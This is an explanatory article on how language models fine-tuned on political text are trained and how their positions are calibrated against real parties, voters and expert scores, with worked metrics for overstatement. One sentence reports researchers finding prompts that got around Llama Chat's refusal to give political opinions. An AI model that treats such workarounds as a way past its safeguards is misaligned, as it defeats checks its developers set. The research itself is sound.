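# Calibration of political positions in fine-tuned language models

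## What fine-tuning on political text does and what calibration means

A language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to follow a given text. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Since about 2023, researchers have fine-tuned models on speeches, candidates' statements, social media posts and survey answers so that the models answer political questions as a party, an ideological camp or a group of voters would. The resulting models' positions are usually on the intended side of the political spectrum, but they can be too extreme or too moderate. A model of a centre-right party, for example, may produce positions well to the right of the party's own, or positions so mild that few party members would recognise them. Calibration here means that the model's positions match the real ones in direction, strength and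 spread.

### Training a model to answer for a party

Developers begin with a base model, trained only to predict text. Its training data includes a lot of political language, but it is bad at answering political questions. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to five base models and 24 conversational ones. On average, the base models failed to give a usable answer 42% of the time, compared with 11% for the conversational models. The base models' usable answers fell close to the political centre, about where random answers fall, so he treated the result as inconclusive. Rozado later compared the models' wording with remarks in the US Congress and found that base models also lean towards Democratic language, though less than conversational models do.

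Developers turn a base model into a chatbot by training it on requests paired with good replies, and often on ratings of its own replies. The result is an instruction-tuned model. Political fine-tuning can start from either kind of model, and the choice matters because chat models have already been trained to tend toward neutrality. In *Llama meets EU*, Chalkidis and Brandl (2024) gave Meta's Llama Chat a questionnaire on European politics. The model refused to give an opinion on any question until they found prompts that got around the restriction.

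The basic method is supervised fine-tuning. Each training example consists of a prompt and the reply the model should give. Training adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make each successive word of that reply more probable. Chalkidis and Brandl built their examples from European Parliament debates held between 2009 and 2023. The prompt asked for an opinion on the title of a debate, and the reply was a speech by a member of the chosen party group. Training only makes the party's speeches more probable. It doesn't use a left–right scale, and the model's position on any particular tax or treaty is a by-product.

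Adjusting every weight of a large model takes expensive hardware, so much of this work uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A model stores most of its weights in large matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The model then computes with W + BA, and training changes only B and A. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million weights. At a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, and together they hold 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the original number. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, used that rank to tune models of up to 8 billion weights on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

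Preference training uses a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt, for example a conservative and a progressive answer about gun control. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares these probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the starting model, which limits how far the new model drifts. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) uses no frozen copy and adds the preference term to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

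*Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage of reinforcement learning. The model writes a short argument and then a final answer, and it is rewarded when that answer matches the one a real candidate, party or voter gave in a survey. Here the reward does depend on a recorded position, though only a yes, a no or, in some of the data, a neutral.

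### Prompting instead of training

In role-play prompting, the user tells the model which identity to adopt, and the model's weights don't change. *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models* (Korver, Mostagir and Reda, 2026) compared this method with DPO fine-tuning on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using the prompt "You will act as a politically right-wing person" or its left-wing equivalent. Both methods moved the models in the intended direction on the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with an economic and a social axis. The role-playing models tended to sit further left than the fine-tuned ones, whichever side they were playing. Korver and colleagues attribute this to the starting models' slight left lean, which a prompt leaves in place but training shifts towards the training data.

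A prompt can also contain worked examples. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers. For comparison, they put five of the same questions and answers into the original model's prompt. On new economics questions, the five examples produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On criminal justice, the environment and other subjects absent from the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned models shifted further than the prompted ones. The model trained on right-leaning answers shifted by an average of 0.186 on a scale from 0 to 1, scored by another language model.

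Graham and colleagues measured the model's distance from its starting point, not from any real party or electorate. Their experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning moves a model further than a few examples in a prompt do. It can't show whether fine-tuning moves the model too far, because they set no target position.

### Who builds these models, and why

The best-known early examples came from David Rozado, an associate professor at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand. In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) fine-tuned an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family on 354 right-leaning answers to political test questions and 224 longer answers, using machine-generated rephrasings of the questions to enlarge the dataset. He named the result RightWingGPT. He wanted to show how cheaply anyone could change a model's politics, and the computing cost less than $300.

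For his 2024 study, Rozado used a later GPT-3.5 model and much more text. He trained LeftWingGPT on 34,434 snippets, including articles from *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*, and a new RightWingGPT on 31,848, with sources including *National Review* and *The American Conservative*. He intended a third model, DepolarizingGPT, to fall in the middle. All three moved roughly where he wanted them on the tests. But his targets were regions of a chart, and he did not measure where *National Review*'s writers stand, so we don't know whether RightWingGPT was more or less right-wing than they are. The models are now several generations behind current ones, and the study's lasting contribution is showing that a model's political direction is easy to change.

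*Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned to reflect specific political ideologies* (Brown University, 2024) describes conservative models tuned on posts from Truth Social, a platform popular among conservatives, and liberal models tuned on political discussions from Reddit.

Political scientists want to use such models for research. Chalkidis and Brandl call theirs "data-driven mirrors of the parties' ideologies" and hope scholars will question the models about party positions. *ParliaBench* (2025) covers models fine-tuned to write British parliamentary speeches in the style of a given party.

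Survey researchers have a related interest, since interviewing a simulated respondent costs almost nothing. Berdoz and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss candidates, six German parties and 21 American voters. They envision "digital twins" that might one day vote on a citizen's behalf, but they warn strongly against any real-world use of the current models.

Models fine-tuned on political text can also be used to inform voters. In Switzerland, 85% of parliamentary candidates fill in a profile on smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates, and one voter in five consults it before an election. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) trained models on 100,000 comments that candidates had written there to explain their answers. Campaigns, partisan media and advocacy groups, which Korver and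 colleagues list as likely users, would want a model mainly to draft material. Text that leans in the intended direction may be enough for a campaign, but a voter comparing two neighbouring parties needs text precise enough to tell them apart.

### Direction, strength and spread

A political position is a place on a scale. The scale can cover a single question, as in the European questionnaire that Chalkidis and Brandl used, where answers range in five steps from complete disagreement to complete agreement. It can also summarize a whole record. For example, the ideology score for members of the US Congress runs from 0 (most progressive) to 1 (most conservative), based on the bills they co-sponsor.

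A position's direction is the side of the midpoint it falls on, and its strength is its distance from the midpoint. Paschalides and colleagues illustrate the difference with two demands from the American left. "Ban fossil fuels immediately" is an example of their most progressive category, and "Transition to renewable energy over a decade" is an example of the more moderate category next to it. Both fall on the same side of the midpoint, but a politician who holds the second view would object to being credited with the first.

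Suppose a party wants a fuel tax lowered. On a scale from −2 (abolish the tax) through 0 (leave it alone) to +2 (raise it steeply), the party stands at −1. A model tuned on the party's speeches writes, "The party opposes the fuel tax." Most readers will take that to mean −2. The sentence gets the direction of the party's position right but overstates its strength. A test that checks only whether the party is for or against the tax will still count the answer as correct.

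Models can identify which party emphasizes an issue most without being able to estimate how much a given party emphasizes it. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) tested seven general-purpose models on eight parties in Japan and South Korea. They checked the answers against data from the Manifesto Project, whose coders record what share of each party's manifesto goes to each issue. When asked which of four parties puts most emphasis on an issue, the models were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for always naming the same party. When asked to place one party on a four-step scale of emphasis, they were right 22.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% for always answering "not a stated priority".

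The models tended to overstate how much priority parties gave to issues. They called an issue a moderate or core priority in 72.2% of cases, and the coded manifestos supported that in 33.7%. When Attia and Chudziak put the coded levels into the prompt, accuracy rose to 95.6%, so the scale was usable. These models had no political fine-tuning, and the study measured how much a party writes about an issue, not which side it takes. It is still good evidence that a model can rank parties correctly and misjudge the distances between them.

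Spread is the variation of positions within one party or group. Chalkidis and Brandl found that their tuned models matched the Greens, the left-wing group and the far-right group better than they matched the centre-right European People's Party and the Social Democrats, even though those last two had supplied the most speeches. They suspect the reason is that these are "big tent" parties, whose members disagree with one another. Even an accurate single position for such a party describes only the average of its members' views.

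An average can also mislead about an individual. Rozado points out that a score near the centre may belong to someone with moderate views on everything or with strong views on both sides that cancel out.

Simulated survey respondents can also vary in the wrong way. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) cites earlier warnings that synthetic survey data flatten the differences between demographic groups. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports too much variation within each simulated person, whose answers agree less often than those of a human asked the same question twice. Adding random noise to the answers makes the simulated group look more varied but makes each person in it less consistent.

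### Two senses of calibration

In machine learning, calibration usually concerns confidence. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain, and the same standard applies to a model that attaches probabilities to its answers. Attia and Chudziak use the word in roughly this way. Claude Sonnet, one of the models they tested, answered that it did not know on 54.2% of the placement questions, while most of the others rarely did so, although their accuracy was similar.

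For politically fine-tuned models, the relevant sense of calibration compares the model's position with a reference position, meaning the measured position of the real party, politicians or voters that the model is supposed to match. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* uses the term this way when it adjusts simulated answers to fit published survey totals, separately for Democrats, independents and Republicans.

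A model can be well calibrated even if its errors all lean in the same political direction. Suppose a model makes a hundred statements that a party wants to abolish a tax, each with 60% confidence. Sixty are true, so the model is calibrated. In the other forty cases, the party only wanted to cut the tax, so the statements as a whole make the parties seem more radical than they are.

### Overstatement and understatement

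Overstatement means that the model's position is further from the centre than the reference position, on the same side, as in the fuel-tax sentence. Understatement means that the model's position is closer to the centre. If the model had replied that the party was content with the present tax, it would have understated the party's position by one step. A reply that the party wants the tax raised would be neither, because it gets the direction wrong.

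A shift in a model's political positions after fine-tuning is not enough to show that the model overstates the positions of real parties or politicians. The inflated priorities in Attia and Chudziak's study concern emphasis rather than position, and Graham and colleagues did not compare the shifts they recorded with a real party. Paschalides and colleagues come closer to a direct test. They ask fine-tuned models which bills they would co-sponsor and compute ideology scores from the answers using the same method as for members of Congress, which places models and politicians on one scale.

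By contrast, Berdoz and colleagues placed their Swiss models on a political map drawn from the answers of all candidates in the 2023 national elections. The models of both left-wing and right-wing candidates were closer to the centre than the candidates themselves. Ordinary inaccuracy may explain part of this shift. A candidate at the edge of the map has given nearly all the answers that place someone there, so almost any mistake by the model moves it towards the middle.

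## Choosing reference positions and test questions

Berdoz and colleagues could tell that their Swiss models were too moderate because the candidates had already answered the same survey questions. Most developers have no such record for the party they want to imitate, so they have to choose a source for the party's real position and a way of questioning the model that produces comparable answers. Both choices affect the result. The same model can overstate a party's position when compared with one reference and understate it when compared with another.

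### Sources of reference positions

*The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) presents the latest wave covered here of a survey in which political scientists place European parties on numbered scales. According to Pew Research Center's *NATO Gets High Marks From Member States*, the organisers asked 609 specialists to rate 279 parties. One scale covers economic policy, and another, known as GAL–TAN, runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. The scores suit calibration well because experts can consider a party's whole record, including how far it wants to take its policies. Experts may understand the same scale differently, so the organisers check for this by having all of them rate the same hypothetical parties.

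Expert scores usually need to be converted before they can be compared with a model's scores. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) compares language models' scores for 25 parties with Chapel Hill's environmental scale, which runs from 0 (strongly pro-environment) to 10. The formula (10 − x)/2 reverses the scale and halves its range, so an expert score of 2 becomes a 4 out of 5. Even after conversion, a model can rank the parties correctly but score every one too high by the same amount.

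Election manifestos are a second source. The Manifesto Project's coders split each manifesto into short statements and assign each statement to a policy category. The most widely used left–right score drawn from this coding is RILE, which *Hierarchical Structured Model for Fine-to-coarse Manifesto Text Analysis* (2018) defines as the difference between right and left positions across a manifesto's sentences. As a percentage, it is

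RILE = 100 × (R − L) / N,

where R and L are the numbers of right-wing and left-wing statements and N is the number of all statements. A manifesto with 60 right-wing and 40 left-wing statements out of 200 scores 10. If the party adds 200 statements about sport and museums, the score falls to 5, although no policy has changed. A model that still matched the party's policies would now seem to overstate them. Lowe, Benoit and colleagues (2011), in *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts*, propose a scale that uses the logarithm of the ratio between opposing statements. In this example the ratio stays at 60 to 40, so the extra statements make no difference.

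Parliamentary votes record what a party did. Co-sponsorship, which is used to compute ideology scores for the US Congress, is a similar record. A single vote is only for or against, so it takes many votes to show how strongly a party holds a position. Coalition agreements and tactics also affect votes. For example, a governing party may vote down an opposition motion that it agrees with.

Parties state their own positions when they fill in voting advice questionnaires, such as smartvote or its German counterpart, the Wahl-O-Mat. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) collected 239 statements from questionnaires in seven European countries for *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*. They prefer this source because researchers can compare a model's answers directly with a party's, without an outsider deciding which answer is left-wing. But each questionnaire has only 20 to 60 questions, and its editors choose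 which issues to include. Many allow only agreement, disagreement or neutrality, so the answers show little about how strongly a party holds a position.

Finally, surveys such as the European Election Study, the source for *European democracy in action?*, record voters' own views. Some also ask voters to place the parties on a scale, which gives a different reference from the voters' own positions. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) uses such placements alongside coded manifestos and Chapel Hill scores.

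### Why politicians and their voters differ

People who vote for a party because of its leader, out of habit or over a single issue may disagree with much of its programme. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash recommend a party to 6,022 German survey respondents, using only their policy views and priorities. For most respondents, the recommended party was closer to their policy views than the party they supported. However, Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard calculation of policy distance did, and it hardly ever recommended the left-wing parties Die Linke and BSW. Because of this slant, the study is better evidence that voters disagree with their parties than of how much they disagree.

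Whether a model counts as overstating a party's position can depend on whether it is compared with the party's politicians or its voters. Suppose all the politicians in the fuel-tax example want the tax lowered, a position of −1. Of the party's voters, 60% agree and 40% would leave the tax alone, so their average is −0.6. A model at −1 matches the politicians but overstates the voters' position. Voters who chose the party for unrelated reasons tend to pull its voters' average on an issue towards that of the whole electorate, so a model tuned on politicians' speeches will often look too extreme when compared with a voter survey.

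Researchers also need to measure the distance to the target group itself. Graham and colleagues compared their models with American voters on 1,506 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. Their score is 1 when a model's distribution of answers is identical to a group's, and it falls as the two move apart along the answer scale. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans. After training on left-leaning economics answers, it scored 0.701 and 0.628. The model had moved slightly further from the Democrats and a good deal further from the Republicans, so the gap between the two scores grew. That gap alone could be mistaken for a move towards the Democrats. Training on right-leaning answers did bring the model closer to Republicans, with a score of 0.703.

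### Five party models and a European questionnaire

Chalkidis and Brandl used LoRA to tune five versions of the 2023 model Llama 2 13B Chat, one for each of five groups in the European Parliament. Their reference was EUandI, a voting advice questionnaire published for the 2019 European election. Its 22 statements cover seven subjects, including immigration, the environment and European integration. The questionnaire's creators recorded every national party's answers, with a quotation to justify each one.

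Chalkidis and Brandl first tested the untuned model on the positions of German, French and Greek parties. In one test, they named a party and asked the model for that party's answer to each statement. In another, they supplied a quotation from the party instead of its name. The table compares the results with those of the tuned models.

| Group in the European Parliament | Speeches available | Untuned model's accuracy, given the party's name | Untuned model's accuracy, given the party's quotation | Tuned model's match with the party's answers |
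|---|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (EPP, centre-right) | 25,455 | 47.6% | 59.1% | Poor |
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D, centre-left) | 20,042 | 73.3% | 85.6% | Mixed; slightly too critical of the EU |
| Identity and Democracy (ID, far right) | 6,970 | 67.7% | 56.0% | Close |
| European United Left (GUE/NGL, left) | 6,780 | 78.5% | 83.1% | Close only in the written justifications; slightly too pro-EU |
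| Greens | 6,398 | 81.3% | 90.5% | Close |

The tuned models chose an answer option and then justified it, but the justification often contradicted the choice. For example, a model might choose "completely agree" and then argue against the statement. Chalkidis and Brandl therefore read the justifications and coded the positions by hand. For the Greens and ID, the chosen options, the hand-coded positions and the party's real answers agreed closely. For the left-wing group, only the hand-coded positions came close to the real answers, so a researcher who scored only the options would have rejected a model whose arguments were mostly right. For the EPP, the three differed clearly.

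The reference position may explain part of the EPP model's poor result. When Chalkidis and Brandl tried to work out German parties' answers themselves, they were right 90% of the time for the Greens but only 75% for the CDU, an EPP member. The group's reference position also combines the answers of national parties that don't always agree, and those answers are from 2019, while the speeches run from 2009 to 2023. The study shows which models missed their targets, but it doesn't establish whether the EPP model was too extreme or too moderate.

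Other evidence on "big tent" parties is mixed. In the British speech models of *ParliaBench*, the match with a party depended mainly on the amount of training text and the coherence of the party's ideology, but the differences between the parties' difficulty scores were small and not statistically significant. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) used role-play prompting to have Llama 3 70B predict how members would vote. The predictions were better for the broad parties, with accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.924 for the Social Democrats and 0.786 for the EPP, compared with 0.528 for ID. One likely reason is that members of a broad party argue in debates but then mostly vote together. If so, a party's votes can be easy to match even when its opinions are hard to match.

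### Simulated votes in three parliaments

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) used real votes on a much larger scale. They collected 2,701 Dutch motions with the votes of 15 parties, 10,584 Norwegian motions with the votes of 9 parties, and 2,480 Spanish initiatives with the votes of 10 parties. They cut each motion down to the clauses that propose an action, because the preambles contain persuasive language. They then prompted the model to vote on the motion and reply only "for" or "against", with abstention as a third option for the Spanish initiatives.

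Chen and colleagues used partial least squares regression to place models and parties on one map. The method finds combinations of votes that rise and fall with the parties' Chapel Hill expert scores, then uses them to predict a score from any voting record. The researchers checked the method by leaving out one party at a time. The votes accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation in the expert scores. The researchers then applied the same formula to the models' votes.

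None of the models had been tuned to represent a party, so the results show their default positions. In all three countries, the models fell mostly in the centre-left and voted least often with right-wing parties. The Dutch map shows why a single left–right score can mislead. On economic policy, the models scored roughly 4 to 6, similar to progressive parties such as D66 and GroenLinks-PvdA. On the cultural scale, those parties scored around 1 to 2 and the models around 5 to 6. A developer who wanted a model to represent GroenLinks-PvdA and checked only the economic score would miss that the model understates the party's cultural progressivism by about four points.

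The map can make an erratic model look moderate. Chen and colleagues fitted it to at most 15 parties per country, all of which vote fairly consistently. If a model votes erratically, its errors may cancel out and place it near the middle. It therefore helps to check how often the model and each party cast the same vote, as Chen and colleagues did.

Chen and colleagues also measured each model's confidence from the probabilities of the words "for" and "against". The GPT models were nearly always certain, but confidence in a vote doesn't indicate a strong position.

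In all three countries, GPT-4o mini became less likely to support motions when Chen and colleagues attributed them to right-wing parties. Llama 2 7B tended to become more supportive whichever party they named. Anyone testing a party model should therefore leave out the sponsor's name, unless they want to study its effect. Rewording the instruction changed some of the smaller models' votes but rarely those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o mini, and it barely moved the overall positions on the map. Mistral 7B failed to give a usable vote on 14.9% of the Dutch motions.

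### Forced choices and free text

A forced-choice question makes the model pick one of several fixed answers. The answers are easy to score and to compare with a questionnaire that a political party has filled in, but they can depend on the question's format.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested ten language models with the Political Compass, which has 62 propositions and four answer options, none of them neutral. Without an instruction to choose, every model failed to pick an option for about a quarter of the propositions or more. When the models were told to choose, small changes in wording changed the results substantially. Mistral 7B scored −3.6 on the economic axis when asked for its "perspective" on the propositions and −6.0 when asked how it "perceives" them. For both Mistral and GPT-3.5, the largest difference between wordings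 exceeded the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart.

Röttger and colleagues then had the two models write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about the same propositions. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. This suggests that the fixed options encouraged the models to agree. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) lists the same tendency as a risk of multiple-choice tests and adds free-text questions for that reason.

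A model's tendency to agree with statements can be mistaken for a political position. Ceron and colleagues simulated a model that agrees with every statement in their seven-country collection. The simulated model matched left-wing and centre parties better than right-wing ones, because right-wing parties disagreed with the statements more often. A tuned model that agrees too readily could therefore appear to move left without any change in its views on policy.

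To detect such habits, Ceron and colleagues rephrased each statement, negated it, replaced it with its opposite and reversed the order of the answer labels. They sampled 30 answers to each prompt and accepted a result only if the share of positive answers was clearly above 55% or below 45%. Base models gave no reliable answers. Llama 2 70B was about as consistent as human respondents when the wording changed, with an agreement score of 0.89 against their 0.90. It was less consistent than they were when statements were negated, scoring −0.36 against their −0.69, where −1 is perfect consistency. These models are old, and larger ones did better in the study, so current models may well be more consistent. But many politically tuned models are small, so developers can't assume that theirs will answer consistently.

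The order of the options can also distort a measured shift. Graham and colleagues gave their models 159 choices between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, and initially always listed the right-leaning answer first. With this order, training on right-leaning economics answers appeared to lower the share of left-leaning choices by 38 percentage points. When they averaged over both orders, the drop was 27 points. Fine-tuning had strengthened the model's preference for the first option, so always listing the right-leaning answer first inflated the apparent move to the right.

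Free text is closer to how people use chatbots, but it brings its own errors. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), models gave their views on politicians' social media posts by multiple choice, by replying and by commenting. Some disagreements between the methods arose because the model avoided taking a position or wrote about a side issue, which doesn't show that its stance is unstable. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) notes that models may recognise closed questions as test items and answer differently for that reason. It also shows that the filler phrases researchers insert to make free-text templates grammatical often carry a stance, which shifts the result. A human or automatic reader must also interpret each free-text answer, and the reader's mistakes add to the model's own.

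Pairwise questions avoid scales altogether. In one replication in *JEV versus LLMs*, a model sees the names of two parties and picks the more right-wing one. A Bradley–Terry model then gives each party a score θ, such that the probability of choosing party i over party j is

P(i over j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)).

Adding 5 to every party's score leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no natural midpoint. Researchers can use it to tell which party is further right, but they have to link it to another scale before they can say that a model places a party too far from the centre.

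### What the Political Compass can measure

The Political Compass is the most familiar test in this field, and its two scores run from −10 to +10. Its publishers don't disclose the scoring formula, so *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reconstructs it from the scores of many submitted sets of answers. Changing an answer from one extreme option to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average for an economic proposition, and the social score by 0.47 for a social one. Reversing four or five economic answers can therefore move a model's economic score by about five points, a quarter of the scale. According to *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), only 18 of the 62 propositions count towards the economic score, and the official translations may not be equivalent, so scores from different languages are hard to compare.

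Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, examined how fine-tuning affects scores on the test. They fine-tuned four small models, from the Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma families, on four pairs of datasets. Each pair had one political and one non-political dataset for the same type of task, such as news articles and film reviews, or political questions and mathematics problems. They obtained 2,693 test results using ten prompt wordings and several generation settings.

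Fine-tuning on political text shifted the scores no more often than fine-tuning on other text. Across both axes, non-political text produced a statistically significant shift in 26 of 32 comparisons and political text in 24 of 32. Training Mistral to summarise scientific papers moved its economic score by 4.28 points, while training it to summarise political news moved it by 2.36. Results on another questionnaire, 8 Values, followed the same general pattern.

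These counts record whether a score moved, not how far or in which direction, so they don't show that content is irrelevant. On the social axis, Llama 3 trained on political conversations ended up 2.25 points from Llama 3 trained on general conversations. Graham and colleagues also found that scores broadly follow content. GPT-4.1 started at −8.38 on the economic axis and moved to −10.00 after training on left-leaning economics answers and to −4.00 after training on right-leaning ones. But balanced answers to the same questions moved it to −3.50, further right than the right-leaning answers did. Perhaps training on balanced text just made the model less inclined to take the left-wing side of a proposition. Whatever the reason, a move to the right on this test doesn't show that a model has learned right-wing positions.

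Rozado, and separately Korver and colleagues, used the test on models trained in opposite political directions. If training shifts both models in a study by a similar amount whatever the text, the shift cancels out when they are compared, so the finding that their politics differ is fairly safe. Each model's own position is less certain. Korver and colleagues' explanation of why role-playing models sat further left than tuned ones is also weaker, because fine-tuning on any text might have produced some of that difference.

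Using the Political Compass to compare the direction of models' leanings is still justified. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) covers an experiment with millions of answers, too many for free text to be practical, and cites Rozado's finding that this direction is consistent across tests. Calibration also needs a real party's position on the same scale, and the Political Compass doesn't include the parties' own answers. The Wahl-O-Mat includes them, and Graham and colleagues used its 38 statements to compare their models with German parties. The model trained on right-leaning economics answers written in an academic style still agreed most with the Greens, at 74.6%, while one trained on the same content in a chatbot's style agreed most with the liberal FDP, at 76.6%.

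### A procedure for choosing both

A developer can settle the reference and the questions in this order, before seeing any results from the tuned model:

1. Write down whose position the model should represent, and when. "The party's members of parliament in 2025" is specific enough, and "conservatives" isn't.
2. Take the reference from those people and that period. For a model of politicians, use their votes or their own questionnaire answers. For a model of voters, use a survey of voters.
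3. Find a second reference of another kind and convert both to one scale. If experts and the party's own answers differ by a full point, a model error of half a point means little.
4. For a broad party, collect individual members' answers as well as the average, so that the model has a spread to match.
5. Choose the question format that is closest to the intended use: questionnaire items for a voting guide, free text for a drafting tool, motions for predicting votes. Put some of the questions in a second format and have people read a sample of the justifications.
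6. Vary the wording, include negated statements, reverse the order of the options and draw several answers each time. Report how many questions the model answered inconsistently or not at all. Dropping them silently can change the average position.
7. Give the same questions to the original model and to a copy fine-tuned on non-political text of similar length and style. If that copy moves as far as the party model, the shift is no evidence that the model has learned the party's positions.

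## Calculating whether a position is overstated

Researchers need a measure of overstatement that takes account of the side a party is on. Averaging the differences between the model's positions and the reference positions on a shared scale can hide overstatement completely. If a model places a left-wing party too far left and a right-wing party too far right, the two errors have opposite signs and cancel out. Researchers also need further measures for the errors that a measure based on the party's side misses.

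In a hypothetical example, four parties stand at 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), with the centre at 5. A model places them at 1, 3.5, 7 and 9.5.

### Errors towards the poles

Let r be a party's reference position and m the model's position for it. The outward error is

e = s × (m − r),

where s is +1 for a party to the right of the centre and −1 for a party to the left. A positive result means that the model overstates the party's position. In the example, the four outward errors are 1, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and their mean is 1.0. The plain differences, m − r, are −1, −0.5, 1 and 1.5. Their mean is only 0.25, which looks like a nearly accurate model with a slight lean to the right.

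A negative outward error can mean that the model understates a party's position or that it puts the party on the wrong side of the centre. For a party at 4, an estimate of 4.5 is an understatement with an error of −0.5, while an estimate of 6 is on the wrong side, with an error of −2. The estimate is on the wrong side whenever the error is negative and larger in size than the party's distance from the centre. These cases are best counted separately, because averaging them in makes a model that confuses left and right look moderate. A party exactly at the centre has no outward direction, so only the size of its error is meaningful.

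The ends of the scale limit how far a model can overstate a party's position. A model can overstate a party at 8 by two points at most and can't overstate a party at 10, so a small mean outward error for radical parties is weak evidence of accuracy. The result also depends on the choice of centre. If a researcher used the average voter's position, say 6.5, as the centre, moving a party from 6 to 7 would put it on the wrong side instead of overstating its position.

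### Errors relative to a group's spread

An error of 1.5 points is serious for a party whose members nearly all agree, and less so for a party whose members are scattered across half the scale. The z-score divides the error by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far its members typically stand from their average:

z = (m − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the party with a mean position of 8 has a standard deviation of 0.5. The model's position of 9.5 then has a z-score of 3, which puts it further right than almost every member. If the standard deviation is 2, the z-score is 0.75, and many members are further right than the model.

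Paschalides and colleagues, who use z-scores to compare fine-tuned Phi-2, Mistral and Llama-3 models with members of Congress, treat any value between −1 and 1 as good alignment. This rule tests whether a model could pass for a member of the group, but it is a loose test of whether the model matches the group's average. With a sample of 100 members and a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the average is 0.2, so a model 1.5 points from the average still meets the rule despite being more than seven standard errors away. The rule is also easiest to satisfy for parties whose members' positions vary most.

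The sign of a z-score shows the direction of the error along the scale, not whether the error is towards or away from the centre. On the congressional ideology score, where 0 is the progressive end, a positive z-score for a progressive group means the model is too moderate. Multiplying the z-score by s, as in the outward error, removes this ambiguity.

### Whether the model stretches differences between parties

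The calibration slope describes all the parties at once. It is the slope of the straight line that best fits the model's positions plotted against the reference positions:

slope = Σ(r − r̄)(m − m̄) / Σ(r − r̄)²,

where r̄ and m̄ are the two averages and Σ means adding up over all parties. In the example the averages are 5 and 5.25, the top of the fraction is 29 and the bottom is 20, so the slope is 1.45. For every point that really separates two parties, the model puts about 1.45 points between them. A slope below 1 would mean that it squeezes them together. The line also passes through 5.25 where the reference is 5, which shows a small shift to the right affecting every party.

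The slope doesn't depend on where the centre is, but both sets of positions must be in the same units. Some researchers first standardise each set to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The slope then equals the ordinary correlation, which cannot exceed 1. In the example it would be 0.998, and the results would no longer show the stretching.

Four parties are too few to estimate the slope precisely. Although the example's parties lie close to the fitted line, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 1.75. Random errors in the reference positions also lower the estimated slope. If a fifth of the variation in expert scores is measurement error, a model with a true slope of 1.25 will appear to have a slope of 1, and its overstatement will go unnoticed.

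Calibration slopes have the opposite meaning in medicine. Medical statisticians fit real outcomes against predictions, so a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, a study of COVID-19 prediction models, reports slopes from 0.37 to 0.85 and interprets them this way. Swapping the axes in the four-party example changes the slope from 1.45 to 0.69.

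A single slope can also average over questions when a model's behavior differs considerably from one question to another. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, descriptions of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey and prompted them, without fine-tuning, to role-play those people and answer 15 attitude questions. They used the human data to estimate the expected answer for each profile, then fitted the models' answers against these estimates. The average slope was 1.15 for Gemini and 0.91 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.94 for the real respondents' answers.

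Gemini's slope was 1.52 on the effects of immigration, so it exaggerated the differences between kinds of people by about half. Its slope was 1.03 on whether to admit immigrants from other ethnic groups, where GPT-5-mini's was 0.66. Both models almost erased the differences in political interest, with slopes of 0.28 and 0.21. Reporting only the averages would make both models look close to correct.

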